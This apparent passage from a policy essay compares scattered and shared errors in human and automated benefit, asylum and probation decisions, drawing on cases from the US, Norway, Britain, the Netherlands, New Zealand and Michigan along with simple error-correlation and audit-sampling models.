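Some of the clearest measurements come from American asylum cases, in which an applicant has to show a well-founded fear of persecution at home. Schoenholtz, Ramji-Nogales and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, obtained the grant rates of all 928 asylum officers who served between 1999 and 2005. These officers interview applicants and make the first decision. Clerks assign cases to them at random within each regional office, so officers in the same office should grant asylum at similar rates if they apply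 the law alike.

Schoenholtz and colleagues compared 527 officers who had each decided at least fifty cases from countries that produce many successful claims, a total of 126,504 cases. They counted the officers whose grant rate was more than 50% above or below their own office's average. In the Region D office, one of 64 officers was that far from the average, compared with 27 of 53 in Region H.

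This measure is somewhat unfair to offices that grant asylum less often. Region D's average was 62%, so an officer there could grant anywhere from 31% to 93% of claims without counting as an outlier, while in Region H, where the average was 26%, the range was only 13% to 39%. But Region A had few outliers even though its average was only 35%, and the raw differences in Region H were large, with officers granting between 0% and 68% of Chinese applications. One officer there decided 273 Chinese cases and granted none.

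Immigration judges, who hear the claims that officers do not grant, differed just as much. One New York judge granted asylum to 5% of Albanian applicants, and another in the same suite of offices granted it to 96%. Schoenholtz and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusual grant rate may be the one who applies the law properly. But if these two judges saw similar cases, their error rates add up to at least 91%, whatever share of applicants deserved asylum. If half did, for example, the first judge wrongly refused at least 45% of her applicants and the second wrongly granted asylum to at least 46%.

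The New York figures also give a rough estimate of the correlation between decisions by the same judge. Nine of the court's 31 judges were outliers, with grant rates from 6% to 91% around an average of 52%. Even if the other 22 all granted exactly 52%, the correlation would be about 0.16 (the variance between the judges' rates, about 0.04, divided by 0.52 × 0.48). That is ten times the median that Stuart and colleagues found among patients of one general practice. The correlation is between outcomes, since nobody knows which decisions were errors. Only about one pair of cases in thirty has the same judge, so if the judges' habits are unrelated, the average correlation over the whole court is about 0.005. The court's total changes little from year to year, although an applicant's chances depend heavily on which judge she gets.

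Benefit decisions show a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. Schoenholtz and colleagues cite a 1972 article by Robert Dixon on 252 examiners who heard appeals against refusals of Social Security disability benefits. Most of them, 153, reversed between 36% and 55% of the refusals, but 26 reversed only 21% to 30%, and 19 reversed 66% to 80%. Reversal rates alone are not enough to separate an examiner's habits from the mix of cases the examiner received. *Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) cites a 2011 analysis that still found marked differences between officials who decide disability claims.

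The asylum data also contain a hint of shared error. Officers in Region C granted 72% of Chinese applicants' claims, and only three of the 42 officers were outliers. Officers in Region H granted 15%. Applicants with weaker claims may have settled in some parts of the country more than others, but Schoenholtz and colleagues doubt that this explains a fivefold difference. If it does not, the officers of at least one office were wrong in the same direction. If that office was Region C, its officers would have had little reason to suspect the error, because their colleagues agreed with them.

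Schoenholtz and colleagues suggest that training, supervision and quality checks may explain why some offices are so consistent. They reject quotas and recommend more training and stronger review on appeal. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration lawyer whom the Stanford Law Review asked to respond, cautioned against drastic measures, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. Training and written guidance are sensible remedies for scattered error, but they can also spread one mistaken reading to every official in an agency.

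### Norway's rules on benefits abroad

Norway is outside the European Union but belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), whose citizens may move freely between member countries. Under EEA law, a country may not stop certain cash benefits just because the recipient is staying in another EEA country. But Norway's National Insurance Act requires people who receive sickness benefit, attendance allowance or work assessment allowance to stay in Norway. Where the two conflict, EEA law takes precedence.

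For years the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) applied the domestic rule to people who lived in Norway and travelled elsewhere in the EEA. *Blindsonen* ("The Blind Spot", 2020), the report of a government-appointed committee led by the law professor Finn Arnesen, traces the error to NAV's circulars. These are written instructions that turn the statute into working rules so that caseworkers do not have to interpret it themselves.

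A new European social security regulation took effect in Norway on 1 June 2012. The ministry issued no explanation because it assumed that little had changed, and it left NAV to ensure correct practice through its circulars. NAV's directorate had one official with a broad but general knowledge of EEA law check the new text. The circulars mentioned no doubt about the interpretation. The directorate assumed that if the interpretation was wrong, somebody would challenge it and NAV's appeals unit or the National Insurance Court would correct it.

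Caseworkers followed the circulars and understood the rule to mean that recipients needed permission to go abroad and could get it for at most four weeks a year, the length of a statutory holiday. Many of those who travelled were not on holiday, and some were staying with their families. NAV could trace their journeys through the internet addresses from which they logged in. It stopped their benefits and demanded money back, often without asking whether the journey had interfered with their treatment or return to work. If recipients had not reported a stay abroad and the sum was large enough, NAV generally reported them to the police for fraud.

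Each of the later safeguards relied on NAV's reading. Prosecutors and courts mostly did not check whether the accused had been entitled to the money. Very few defence lawyers noticed the question of European law, and when one raised it in a criminal case, the argument failed on the ground that the accused had to follow "Norwegian rules". The Supreme Court upheld a prison sentence for stays in another EEA country during periods when the recipient had no appointments. Academics who taught and wrote about the benefits did not question the circulars either. According to the committee, several people served prison terms that no court should have imposed. Stortinget's *Åpen høring i kontroll- og konstitusjonskomiteen* (2020) records the former head of the prosecuting authority saying that he regretted without reservation the authority's part in the wrongful convictions.

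In 2017 some judges of the National Insurance Court, which reviews NAV's decisions, became the first to point out that the circulars misstated the regulation. Other judges on the court kept deciding similar cases without noticing the problem. A year and a half passed before NAV's directorate approached the ministry about changing the practice, and NAV did not publish internal notices of the change until two years after the first ruling. It told the head of the prosecuting authority in October 2019.

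NAV had earlier chances to correct its reading. A few caseworkers had expressed doubts about the circulars in informal internal channels, but nobody answered them. When claimants challenged the reading, NAV sometimes reversed the decision but left the circular as it was. Staff who knew EEA law well did not work on these benefits. Some ministry employees who understood the regulation had not known how NAV applied it and were shocked when they found out. *Hvem skal passe på rettsstaten?*, a Norwegian book chapter on the affair, criticises the committee for describing NAV as passive throughout. The criticism has some force, because NAV chose to keep the circular when it reversed decisions based on it, even if nobody there saw this as a choice.

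The error may also be much older than the 2012 circulars. The committee concluded that requiring people to stay in Norway had restricted their right to free movement since 1994, and that the authorities had to review older cases too. Its members disagreed about parts of the law before 2012, and the committee left the final answer to the courts.

### Averaging and Carer's Allowance

Britain's Carer's Allowance case raises almost the same question as the invented wage office, but with the opposite mistake. The benefit goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for a disabled person. In 2025 it paid £83.30 a week to carers who earned no more than £196 a week after tax and certain expenses. A carer who earned a penny more lost the whole payment for that week.

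A carer might earn £150 one week and £230 the next. If the caseworker averages the two weeks, her earnings come to £190 a week and she keeps the allowance for both. If he looks at each week separately, she has to repay £83.30. The regulations permit averaging but do not specify when a caseworker must do it or over what period. In 2003 a social security commissioner, who heard appeals on points of law, called the choice a matter of judgment that might have no single right answer.

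Sayce's *Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (2025) describes how the Department for Work and Pensions narrowed that judgment. In a 2012 case a judge held that a caseworker need not guess a claimant's future earnings. The department took this to mean that staff could average earnings only in advance, never by looking back over what a carer had actually earned. In 2020 it added this view to its internal guidance, apparently without testing it or consulting its own policy and legal teams more widely. The conditions for averaging were so strict that staff told the review "I've never had a case" or said that one came up "once in a blue moon". The team that handled earnings data from the tax authority did not routinely average earnings.

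Staff counted each week's earnings separately because their instructions told them to, although an algorithm selected which alerts from the tax authority they should investigate. Between 2019 and 2024 the department detected an earnings-related overpayment for one in five carers who combined the allowance with paid work. Faulty averaging accounts for only part of that figure, since some carers had earned too much and others had lost out through rules on expenses or pay arrears.

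Sayce also found that decisions within the same system differed over time and between caseworkers. One carer who rang eight or nine times to ask about averaging kept getting different answers. Tribunals also disagreed. In 2023 a judge held that averaging earnings after the event was not necessarily ruled out, and during the review another tribunal averaged a woman's earnings over a full year and cancelled her debt. This testimony and case law cannot show how often two caseworkers would have disagreed about the same claim. It does suggest that staff can agree almost completely on one question, here whether to average past earnings, while giving callers contradictory answers.

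The government accepted all or part of 38 of the review's 40 recommendations. In April 2026 it began reassessing old cases, according to the UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review into overpayments* (2026), a ministerial statement. The department expected to review more than 200,000 cases and possibly reduce, cancel or refund the debts of around 25,000 carers. The minister dated the faulty guidance from April 2015 to September 2025, which puts its start five years before the 2020 text that Sayce criticised. The earlier date fits Sayce's account that the practice had been narrowing since the 2012 case.

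The government's reassessment of Carer's Allowance overpayments covers only averaging and leaves out disputes over expenses, according to *Government to reassess Carer's Allowance overpayments* by Contact, a charity for families with disabled children. Some carers were still waiting in October 2026. That month Timms, the minister, told Milne in a written parliamentary answer that the department already had the information it needed in the vast majority of cases and that carers did not have to do anything (Milne and Timms, 2026, *Carer's Allowance*).

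Other overpayments have continued. The Guardian's *Many carers hit with demands to repay more than £20,000 despite reforms* (2026) reports 32,559 earnings-related overpayments in 2025–26, worth £33 million. The government now plans to withdraw £1 of the allowance for each £1 earned above the limit, but the digital system for this will not be ready before the end of the decade, according to UA.News' *UK plans to abolish benefit-loss rule for carers*.

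### From moderate to near-total correlation

A simple model covers agencies between fully scattered and fully shared error. Suppose head office issues a circular on one rule, and the circular's interpretation has a probability q = 0.2 of being wrong. Caseworkers follow the circular in a fraction f of cases, each case independently of the others, and otherwise interpret the law correctly. Any one claim under the rule is then wrong with probability fq, and any two are both wrong with probability f²q. The error correlation between them is f(1 − q)/(1 − fq).

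| Share of cases in which caseworkers follow the circular | Error correlation under the rule | Wrong decisions per 10,000 claims if the circular is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.08 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 9,000 |
| 100%, as with a program | 1 | 10,000 |

Norwegian caseworkers deciding on stays abroad and British caseworkers deciding on averaging were probably close to the bottom of the table. Replacing them with a program that applied the same interpretation would raise the correlation between errors only slightly. Asylum officers who judge whether a frightened applicant is telling the truth are much nearer the top. No circular could settle that question, and a program that decided it would replace hundreds of differing judgments with one. Automation therefore changes the pattern of error more when an agency had left a question to its staff than when head office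 had already answered it in writing.

The model assumes that officials who depart from the circular are right, which is generous to them. Officials may also ignore guidance out of prejudice or carelessness, as the Boston housing staff did. But disagreement between officials has some value even when nobody knows who is right, because it leaves two similar files with different results.

In both countries, caseworkers still had several ways to produce such a difference. British caseworkers were formally still free to decide on the evidence themselves. The department's published handbook, the Decision Makers Guide, still reflected the legislation and case law, while the narrower internal guidance was not public. A Norwegian caseworker could in principle have looked up the regulation, although the circulars were meant to make that unnecessary. In practice these freedoms had little effect. The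 Arnesen committee received no evidence that any employee had warned that NAV was applying the rules wrongly, as distinct from voicing uncertainty.

Appeals did more, but both agencies tended to limit their effect. NAV reversed individual decisions without correcting its circulars. The British department sometimes chose not to appeal when it lost in the lowest tribunal. That tribunal's decisions bind only the case in hand, and the department feared that the tribunal above would rule against it for all similar cases. A carer who won kept her money, but caseworkers went on applying the old interpretation to everyone else.

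### Automation against the human record

Coglianese and Lai argue that an agency should judge a tool by whether it would do a specific task better than the present staff, not by whether it is perfect, because the staff make errors too. The human failings they list include fatigue, poor memory, racial bias and a preference for evidence that confirms existing beliefs. Groups do not reliably correct these faults, and some research suggests that groups exaggerate a bias their members share. Training and supervising large numbers of officials can be costly or ineffective, whereas one system can treat people across a whole country alike. Once found, an error in a shared algorithm may also be easier to correct than the habits of many officials.

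Coglianese and Lai write mainly about artificial intelligence, and they accept that such tools bring errors of their own, but their case for consistency applies equally to an ordinary program. The asylum figures strongly support it. The fact that judges' errors are unrelated does little to justify a system in which an Albanian's chance of asylum is 5% or 96% depending on the judge. The Norwegian and British cases also support the argument, since they show that an agency with human caseworkers can still repeat an error across a whole class of claims for years.

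Their point about correction holds up only in part. Once NAV accepted that it was wrong, it still had to tell its whole staff, and the first notices set off more internal argument, whereas a programmer could have changed one line of code. But most of the delay after 2017 came earlier, while officials in several bodies considered whether the judges were right and how to respond. Software would not have shortened that discussion. Correcting a program also does not repair old decisions, for which the British government has set aside £75 million over three years.

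It is also harder to define what counts as doing better on a legal question than on a prediction. Several of Coglianese and Lai's examples are predictions, such as which factories are breaking pollution rules. An inspector can check such a prediction by visiting the factory. But whether a carer's wages should be averaged over two weeks or over a year is a legal question that only a court can finally settle.

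An agency may check its program's accuracy by comparing the results with its caseworkers' past decisions. If NAV had done this in 2016, the results of a program containing the faulty reading would have matched those decisions almost perfectly. A program that applied the European regulation correctly would have given a different result for every recipient who had lost benefits merely for staying in another EEA country, and NAV would probably have sent it back to be fixed.

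## How shared errors are noticed, or missed

An agency often learns of a mistake because somebody asks why two decisions that should match do not. Scattered errors constantly produce such mismatches, but a misreading in a program produces few. The misreading does leave other traces, which an agency can find if it looks for them.

### Signals lost and gained

In the hypothetical wage office, three of the fifty officials average irregular wages, while the other forty-seven correctly count them week by week. The table compares the traces these officials leave with the traces left by a program that averages wages for everyone.

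| What somebody might notice | Fifty officials, three of whom average | One program that averages |
|---|---|---|
| Two claimants with the same wages compare letters | The amounts sometimes differ | The amounts match |
| A claimant asks a second official | The answer may change | The answer stays the same |
| Head office compares its branches | Branches with more averagers stand out | No branch stands out |
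| Claimants appeal on this point | Some decisions stand and others fall | All the appeals succeed, or all fail |
| An analyst compares this month with last month | Little changes | Payments drop when the program starts |
| A tester submits an invented claim | The result holds for one official on one day | The result holds for every such claim |

Suppose two women work the same irregular shifts at the same factory and claim for the same idle weeks. With fifty officials deciding claims, one woman may get 300 a week and the other 250, and the second will probably telephone the office. The program wrongly pays both of them 250. It also pays 250 to a neighbour who earned a steady 200 every week, which is the correct amount for her. All three letters list weekly earnings of 200, so the women would conclude that the office had treated them equally.

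Outside researchers also lose the ability to spot possible errors by comparing offices. Schoenholtz and colleagues could question a whole office's asylum decisions because another office had granted far more Chinese claims. If one program had decided every claim, the regional figures would have given no one a reason to question its decisions.

Appeals are harder to interpret. If the tribunal reads the law correctly, the agency loses every appeal against averaging, and twenty defeats out of twenty are far stronger evidence of a wrong rule than a mixture of results. But the agency will see this pattern only if it sorts its appeals by the rule in dispute. Suppose it faces 500 other appeals a year and loses 30% of them. Twenty more defeats raise that figure to about 33%, which is unlikely to prompt an investigation. The agency may also pay the winners and leave the rule alone, as happened when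 Robodebt continued after tribunals had ruled against its averaging. If the tribunal shares the agency's reading, as most Norwegian courts did, the appeals all fail and make the agency's decisions look correct.

### Audits and the auditor's reading of the rule

Random checks do not depend on anyone complaining. Suppose a share f of all decisions is wrong and an auditor draws n files at random from a large caseload. Each file is correct with probability 1 − f, and all n are correct with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong decision is therefore

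1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of decisions are wrong, an auditor who draws 300 files at random has a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, chance of including at least one error, whether the errors are scattered or shared. A shared error that covers many people is easy to sample. If a program gets a tenth of its cases wrong, 30 files give a chance of about 96%. A shared error in a rare situation is much harder to sample. If it affects one case in 500, a sample of 300 has only a 45% chance of including one, and the auditor needs about 1,500 files to reach 95%.

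The formula gives the chance that the sample contains a wrong decision, but the auditor must also recognise it. Quality reviewers normally check decisions against the agency's own guidance. In the wage office, a reviewer who repeats the program's calculation also gets 250 and marks the decision correct. If r is the chance that an auditor recognises a wrong decision when he reads one, the chance that he recognises at least one in the sample is 1 − (1 − fr)^n. If he shares the program's reading, r is zero, and so is this chance, even if he checks every file.

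When r is between zero and one, checking more files makes up for reviewers who miss errors through haste, but not for reviewers who have all learned the same mistake. Suppose r is 10% because the reviewers are hurried and miss nine wrong decisions in ten. With f at 1%, checking 300 files then gives a 26% chance of a finding, and checking 3,000 brings it back to 95%. Suppose instead that r is 10% because all the reviewers attended one training course, and there is a one in ten chance that it taught the correct reading. The chance of a finding from 300 files is then a tenth of 95%, and no number of files can raise it above 10%, because if the course taught the wrong reading, none of the reviewers will notice the error.

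Reviews of this kind can also remove the disagreement among officials that might have exposed the error. If head office adopted averaging as its guidance while the fifty officials were still deciding claims, its reviewers would mark down the forty-seven who counted correctly and approve the three who did not. When the program took over, the recorded error rate on these claims would fall to zero.

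A reviewer who works from the specification can still catch coding slips. If the programmer typed 10 where the specification had 100, the reviewer's hand calculation would differ from the program's amount on the first affected file.

### Ways of testing a program

A program is much easier to test than an office. An invented claim given to one of the fifty officials has a 6% chance of reaching one who averages, and even then the tester learns only about that official. The same claim given to the program shows what will happen to everyone with those facts until somebody changes the code. If the agency keeps proper logs, it can also trace each step of an old decision. After a correction, it can rerun last year's claims and list everyone whose result changes.

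An invented test case can miss an error in the specification if the tester takes the expected answer from that specification. If the statute gives 300 a week but the specification gives 250, the screen will show 250, and the tester will see the mistake only by working out the answer from the statute. The tester also has to think of irregular wages, and a designer who overlooked them when writing the formula may well overlook them again when testing it.

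An agency can instead compare the program with past decisions. This would work well in the wage office, where 47 of the 50 officials had counted correctly, because the program would contradict the old decision in 94% of claims with irregular wages. But if those claims are a tenth of the caseload, the program would still agree with about 90% of all past decisions, and a manager could easily blame careless officials for the rest. The comparison also depends on the old decisions being right, and in Norway it would have confirmed the faulty reading.

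Totals can also reveal an error, because fifty officials never all change their practice at once. Claimants with irregular wages lose 3 a week on average because of the three averagers, and 50 under the program, so their average payment falls by 47 in the month it starts. Across the whole caseload the fall is less than 5, so the analyst has to look at this group separately. The analyst also needs earlier payments for comparison, and there are none if the scheme and the program began together. The fall may also be hard to see if the agency tightened its reading gradually, as the British department did with Carer's Allowance.

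The most direct check is for someone who has the law but not the specification to independently work out what the program should do and compare that with the code. This takes skilled people, but they need to do it only once per rule rather than once per claimant. Dutch inspectors did this kind of check in 2025, working from a published scientific formula instead of a statute.

### The Dutch probation service's risk formula

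The three organisations of the Dutch probation service advise prosecutors and courts about suspects and convicted people, and their advice includes an estimate of whether the person will offend again. Since 2018 staff have used the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OXREC), which turns thirteen characteristics, such as age, sex and drug misuse, into a probability of reoffending within two years and a label of low, medium or high risk. Staff must complete it in every advisory case, which they did about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The software copies the result into the advisory report.

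In February 2026 the Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky Use of Algorithms"), which describes three faults in the service's software. The tool has one formula for people in detention and another for everyone else, and the software swapped them, so the estimates were too high for people who were not in detention and too low for those who were. The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. Finally, the formula for general reoffending used a weight of 0.512 for drug problems instead of the published 0.571, which made the estimates too low for people with drug problems.

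The first two faults cancelled out for people with short detentions. The software classed them as not detained but, because of the swap, applied the formula for detainees, which was the right one for them. If a programmer had noticed and corrected only the swap, the software would have started applying the wrong formula to them.

The service had also made some doubtful choices deliberately. It dropped the question about migration background and gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for it, because that share of the Swedish prisoners whose records the developers used to build the tool had such a background. It treated everyone as free of serious mental illness, which made the estimates too low for people who were ill.

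The inspectors ran every possible combination of answers through the calculation, with and without the faults and these choices. They estimated that the tool put about 21% of cases in the wrong category for general reoffending, with 14.4% of cases rated too low and 6.7% too high. For violent reoffending, where the two formulas differ less, about 6% were in the wrong category. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), rounds the first figure up to about a quarter. These results are for simulated people, and the Inspectorate did not investigate which real defendants got the wrong label, or whether the label changed the advice or the sentence.

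The version history, code and design document showed that the three faults had existed since the service introduced the tool in 2018, about seven years in all. Few people had a realistic chance of noticing them. A risk of 34% that should have been 39% does not look wrong, and no single case can disprove it, since the person may or may not reoffend under either figure. Probation staff often do not learn what happened afterwards. They could see the percentage but not the weights behind it.

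Staff could disagree with the tool if they gave reasons, and in 22% of cases their final judgment differed from its result. The swap should have pushed these disagreements in opposite directions for people inside and outside detention, so sorting them by detention status might have exposed it. But the service had introduced the tool partly to correct its staff's gut feelings, so it had reason to see disagreements as staff mistakes. A training podcast told staff that their own judgment was about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that staff who rated somebody a medium risk could reconsider if the tool's score fell a point or two short of medium.

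Experts had also examined the tool. Before the service adopted it, its developers tested it on Dutch data. This showed how well the model predicted reoffending, but could hardly reveal mistakes in software that staff had not yet used. In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that one of the tool's questions, about the person's neighbourhood, could lead to ethnic profiling, and members of parliament questioned the minister. That debate was about the tool's questions. The formulas and weights were public throughout, but the program that produced the courts' results did not follow them.

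The inspectors had chosen the probation service partly because of the concerns about discrimination, and they found the swapped formulas by comparing the code with the published formulas. They also examined the software for three tools that predict reoffending by male sex offenders, and the only fault they found was a missing step for combining the scores. They told the service's directors about their first findings in July 2025, and the service began to correct the software. The Inspectorate judged that the service's own software tests had been too weak to catch the faults. Working out one invented detainee's risk by hand from the published article, and comparing it with the software's result, would probably have revealed the swap before the first real report went to court.

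### New Zealand's Winter Energy Payment

In New Zealand in 2026, the program applied the law correctly, but the law itself contained a mistake. The Ministry of Social Development automatically pays a Winter Energy Payment to people who receive the state pension, a Veteran's Pension or a main benefit. In 2025 parliament passed the Mandatory Reviews Act under urgency. The act requires people on certain kinds of support to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks, and the ministry suspends support for those who do not reply in time. Pensioners who also received a Disability Allowance or help with housing costs had to complete a review for that extra support. If the review was late, the ministry's system also stopped their Winter Energy Payment.

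The review that the ministry published on 10 September 2026 found that the Act lacked a clause protecting the payment. In *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026), MSD accepts that the omission was its own fault. According to Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS*, the review also found that officials had meant the payment to continue for most pensioners but never obtained an explicit decision to that effect, so nobody wrote it into the bill. Labour, the main opposition party, says in *Luxon and Upston need to apologise to Kiwis* (2026) that the law also skipped the select committee stage, where outsiders can comment on a bill. One of them might have spotted the gap that the ministry's own staff missed.

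The season's payments began on 28 April. On 30 April a member of staff asked why the system had suspended the payment for people under review. Over the next three months more questions came from staff, clients and MPs' offices. The ministry treated each as an individual case and kept replying that the system was working as the legislation intended. Senior leaders did not learn of the full problem until 13 August, fifteen weeks after the first question. Within days the ministry announced that it had restored and backdated the payments.

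The reply was true if "intended" referred to the text of the Act. Staff who checked the system against the statute would have found that they agreed, so the usual reassurance that the computer was applying the rules ended questioning when it should have prompted more. The ministry's standard for automated decisions, described in *Regulatory Impact Statement Automated decision making in the welfare system* (2025), had the same limit. It requires the ministry to be able to show that it took the relevant law and facts into account, and the suspensions would arguably have passed that test. The mistake was exposed because people who knew the payment were surprised by the result. Even afterwards, the prime minister put it down to IT, while the social development minister correctly called it an omission in policy and then in legislation, as the Otago Daily Times recounts in *‘Unacceptable’: Thousands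 of pensioners miss out on Winter Energy Payment*.

The ministry's review also covered a second failure, caused by a shortage of processing capacity and not by the wording of the Act. MSD had expected about a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, but about 80% did, and fewer than expected used the online forms. Staff fell behind, and the system suspended some people whose completed forms had not yet been processed.

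From outside, the backlog and the gap in the law were easy to confuse. Tom Evison, an 84-year-old pensioner, took his documents to the local office a week before the deadline and still received about $200 less than usual that fortnight. In the Otago Daily Times article *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up*, a regional commissioner explains that the backlog had stopped his Disability Allowance and the gap in the law had stopped his Winter Energy Payment. An official who heard a complaint like his in July could reasonably have blamed the backlog for the whole shortfall.

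Once MSD understood the shared error, it could count the people affected quickly because they all fitted one description. It had a first figure within days, although that count missed two groups. Finding the people affected by the backlog took much longer because staff had to go through 51,000 files individually.

For the Winter Energy Payment, the ministry first counted 14,862 people, and its review raised this to 16,270 after finding the two missing groups. The review's figure is the one to use, and two other published figures appear to be typing errors. Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* gives 16,720, which looks like the same number with two digits swapped. *MSD errors just the beginning as the impact of cuts is felt* (2026), a statement by the Public Service Association, a trade union, gives 6,270 pensioners, which looks like 16,270 without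 its first digit.

The union's other figure, 14,450 people hit by the backlog, adds 2,460 people on main benefits to 11,990 with supplementary support. Some people belong to both groups, and the review warned against adding the two figures, so the true number is between 11,990 and 14,450. Some of those suspensions ended before the next payment was due, so the people affected lost no money.

The same ministry had dealt with a smaller fault much faster in January. It affected about 200 pensioners who also received pensions from abroad. When one man's New Zealand pension failed to arrive on a Monday, he telephoned and staff told him there was a system error. The ministry acknowledged the error publicly that week, according to RNZ's *Hundreds of pensions affected by IT error* (2026). His missing payment could not have been mistaken for what the law intended.

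## How large the harm becomes

New Zealand's January pension fault affected far fewer people than the gap in its Winter Energy Payment rules, and the ministry acknowledged it much sooner. The harm from an error depends on how many people it affects, how long it goes uncorrected and how much each person loses. It also depends on whether the same people lose repeatedly and what the loss leads to, such as debt, eviction or prosecution.

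Encoding one reading leaves the loss on each claim unchanged but increases how many people lose money and how often. In the invented wage office, averaging costs the woman with irregular wages 200 on a claim, whether one of the three averaging officials or the program decides it. The program raises the number of people who lose that sum from about 60 to 1,000, and the same people lose it again each time they make such a claim.

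Encoding can make an error last longer or end sooner, because an error in a program is often harder to notice but quicker to stop once the agency accepts that it was wrong. Knock-on losses depend mostly on claimants' savings and on rules about penalties, debt collection and prosecution. Legislatures and departments write those rules, which would also apply to a caseworker's mistake. Encoding still affects knock-on losses indirectly, because repeated losses use up a family's savings.

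### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan began using a program called MiDAS (Michigan Integrated Data Automated System) to decide whether people who had claimed unemployment benefits had committed fraud. Fraud requires intent, so someone who received too much by mistake owes the money back but has not committed fraud. In August 2015 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency began requiring trained staff to review every potential fraud case, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

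That announcement gave totals of about 50,000 cases and 40,000 residents. The Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) describes the finished review, which covered 49,910 people and almost 68,000 cases. Appeals had already settled 4,955 of the cases, or about 7%, and reviewers examined the remaining 62,784. They reversed 85% of the fraud findings in the 40,195 cases the computer had decided alone, and 44% in the 22,589 cases it had referred to an investigator. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong, or 70% of the cases reviewed. Michigan Public's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims* (2017) reported a higher error rate of 93%, which came from an initial review.

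The investigators seem to have caught many of the program's mistakes, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. They still let through almost 10,000 findings that the agency later withdrew.

Most of the people whose fraud findings the agency reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud. In other cases an employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, and the agency later discovered that the claimant had not earned them in the weeks of the claim. This mistake is similar to the one in the invented wage office, with an accusation of fraud added.

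Michigan law allowed a fraud penalty of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, so somebody who had received $1,000 too much could owe more than $5,000. The same penalty would have applied if an official had made the finding, but the program determined how many people faced it. The agency also ran the program on six years of earlier claims, as far back as 2007, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Investigators would have had to reopen those files one at a time.

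The State of Michigan acknowledges in *SOM settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations* (2022) that it collected the debts by seizing paychecks, income tax refunds and other assets. One claimant told Michigan Public (2022) that he had to work twelve-hour days once the deductions began. The agency's review led to refunds of more than $20.8 million, an average of about $470 for each finding it reversed. Individual losses differed widely from that average, since the state had collected nothing from some people and a great deal from others.

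A refund does not cover what a person lost while the money was missing. The state fought claims for such damages for seven years before it agreed to pay $20 million in 2022. According to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants*, a judge gave final approval in January 2024 to the settlement for about 3,200 people, who were to receive more than their direct losses, with extra for those who had suffered a traumatic event. The group was so small, according to news coverage, because only people whose assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 qualified, although the program had been making findings since 2013.

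### The Dutch childcare benefit affair

In the Netherlands, the size of each loss did more damage than the number of people affected, and software had little effect on that size. The Dutch state pays childcare benefit, like other such allowances, as a monthly advance and settles the final amount later (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2025). A parent who was entitled to less than the advance therefore gets a bill for up to a year's payments, and sometimes for several years at once.

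Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs themselves. The tax authority, which ran the scheme, read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid the full cost, including her own share, was entitled to nothing for that year. People came to call this the "all or nothing" reading. Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000 and the state advances €10,000 of it.

| Costs the parent can prove she paid | Repayment under "all or nothing" | Repayment in proportion to the missing costs |
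|---|---|---|
| €12,000 | €0 | €0 |
| €11,500 | €10,000 | about €417 |
| €10,000 (no contribution of her own) | €10,000 | about €1,667 |

The highest administrative court, a division of the Council of State, accepted the "all or nothing" reading until October 2019, when it held that the authority could scale the benefit to what the parent had paid. Until then, the court applied the same reading to parents who appealed, much as happened to Norwegian claimants. Careful caseworkers in place of the tax authority's software would have had to send those parents the same bills.

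Software had more effect on who was checked. From 2013 the authority used a risk model to select applications for staff to examine, and one factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that this was discriminatory. Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency of fraud. The model and these group investigations concentrated the harm, while the reading of the law determined how much each parent lost. Under a proportionate reading, the parent in the last row would have owed €1,667 instead of €10,000, even with the same model.

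The government had assessed all of the more than 69,000 parents who applied for compensation by the end of 2025, according to a letter on the website of the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). It recognised 43,753 of them as victims, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), a set of government answers to the lower house. A recognised parent receives at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly this minimum after a full assessment, and the average was about €40,400.

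The recovery operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including just over €1.7 billion for these payments to parents. The rest covered things such as paying off parents' debts, supporting their children and running the operation. The government has budgeted €11.3 billion in total and hopes to finish by the end of 2027. That target looks doubtful for parents whose actual losses exceed the standard payment. In June 2026 the Council of State found that decisions on their claims had stalled completely, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*. In September the foundation that handles most of these claims was settling about 300 a month but needed to settle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*.

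A judgment of 25 November 2026 by the district court in The Hague shows how losses built up within one family. The details come from *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*, an article on the opinionated news site De Dagelijkse Standaard. Over eight benefit years, the tax authority reclaimed, withheld or offset more than €200,000 from a mother of three, part of it correctly. It also set the debts against her housing and healthcare allowances, so a dispute about childcare left her with less money for rent. In 2017 it began seizing part of her wages, leaving her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718, and it continued until 2022. She said she had lost her home twice because of the debts, and the state did not dispute this.

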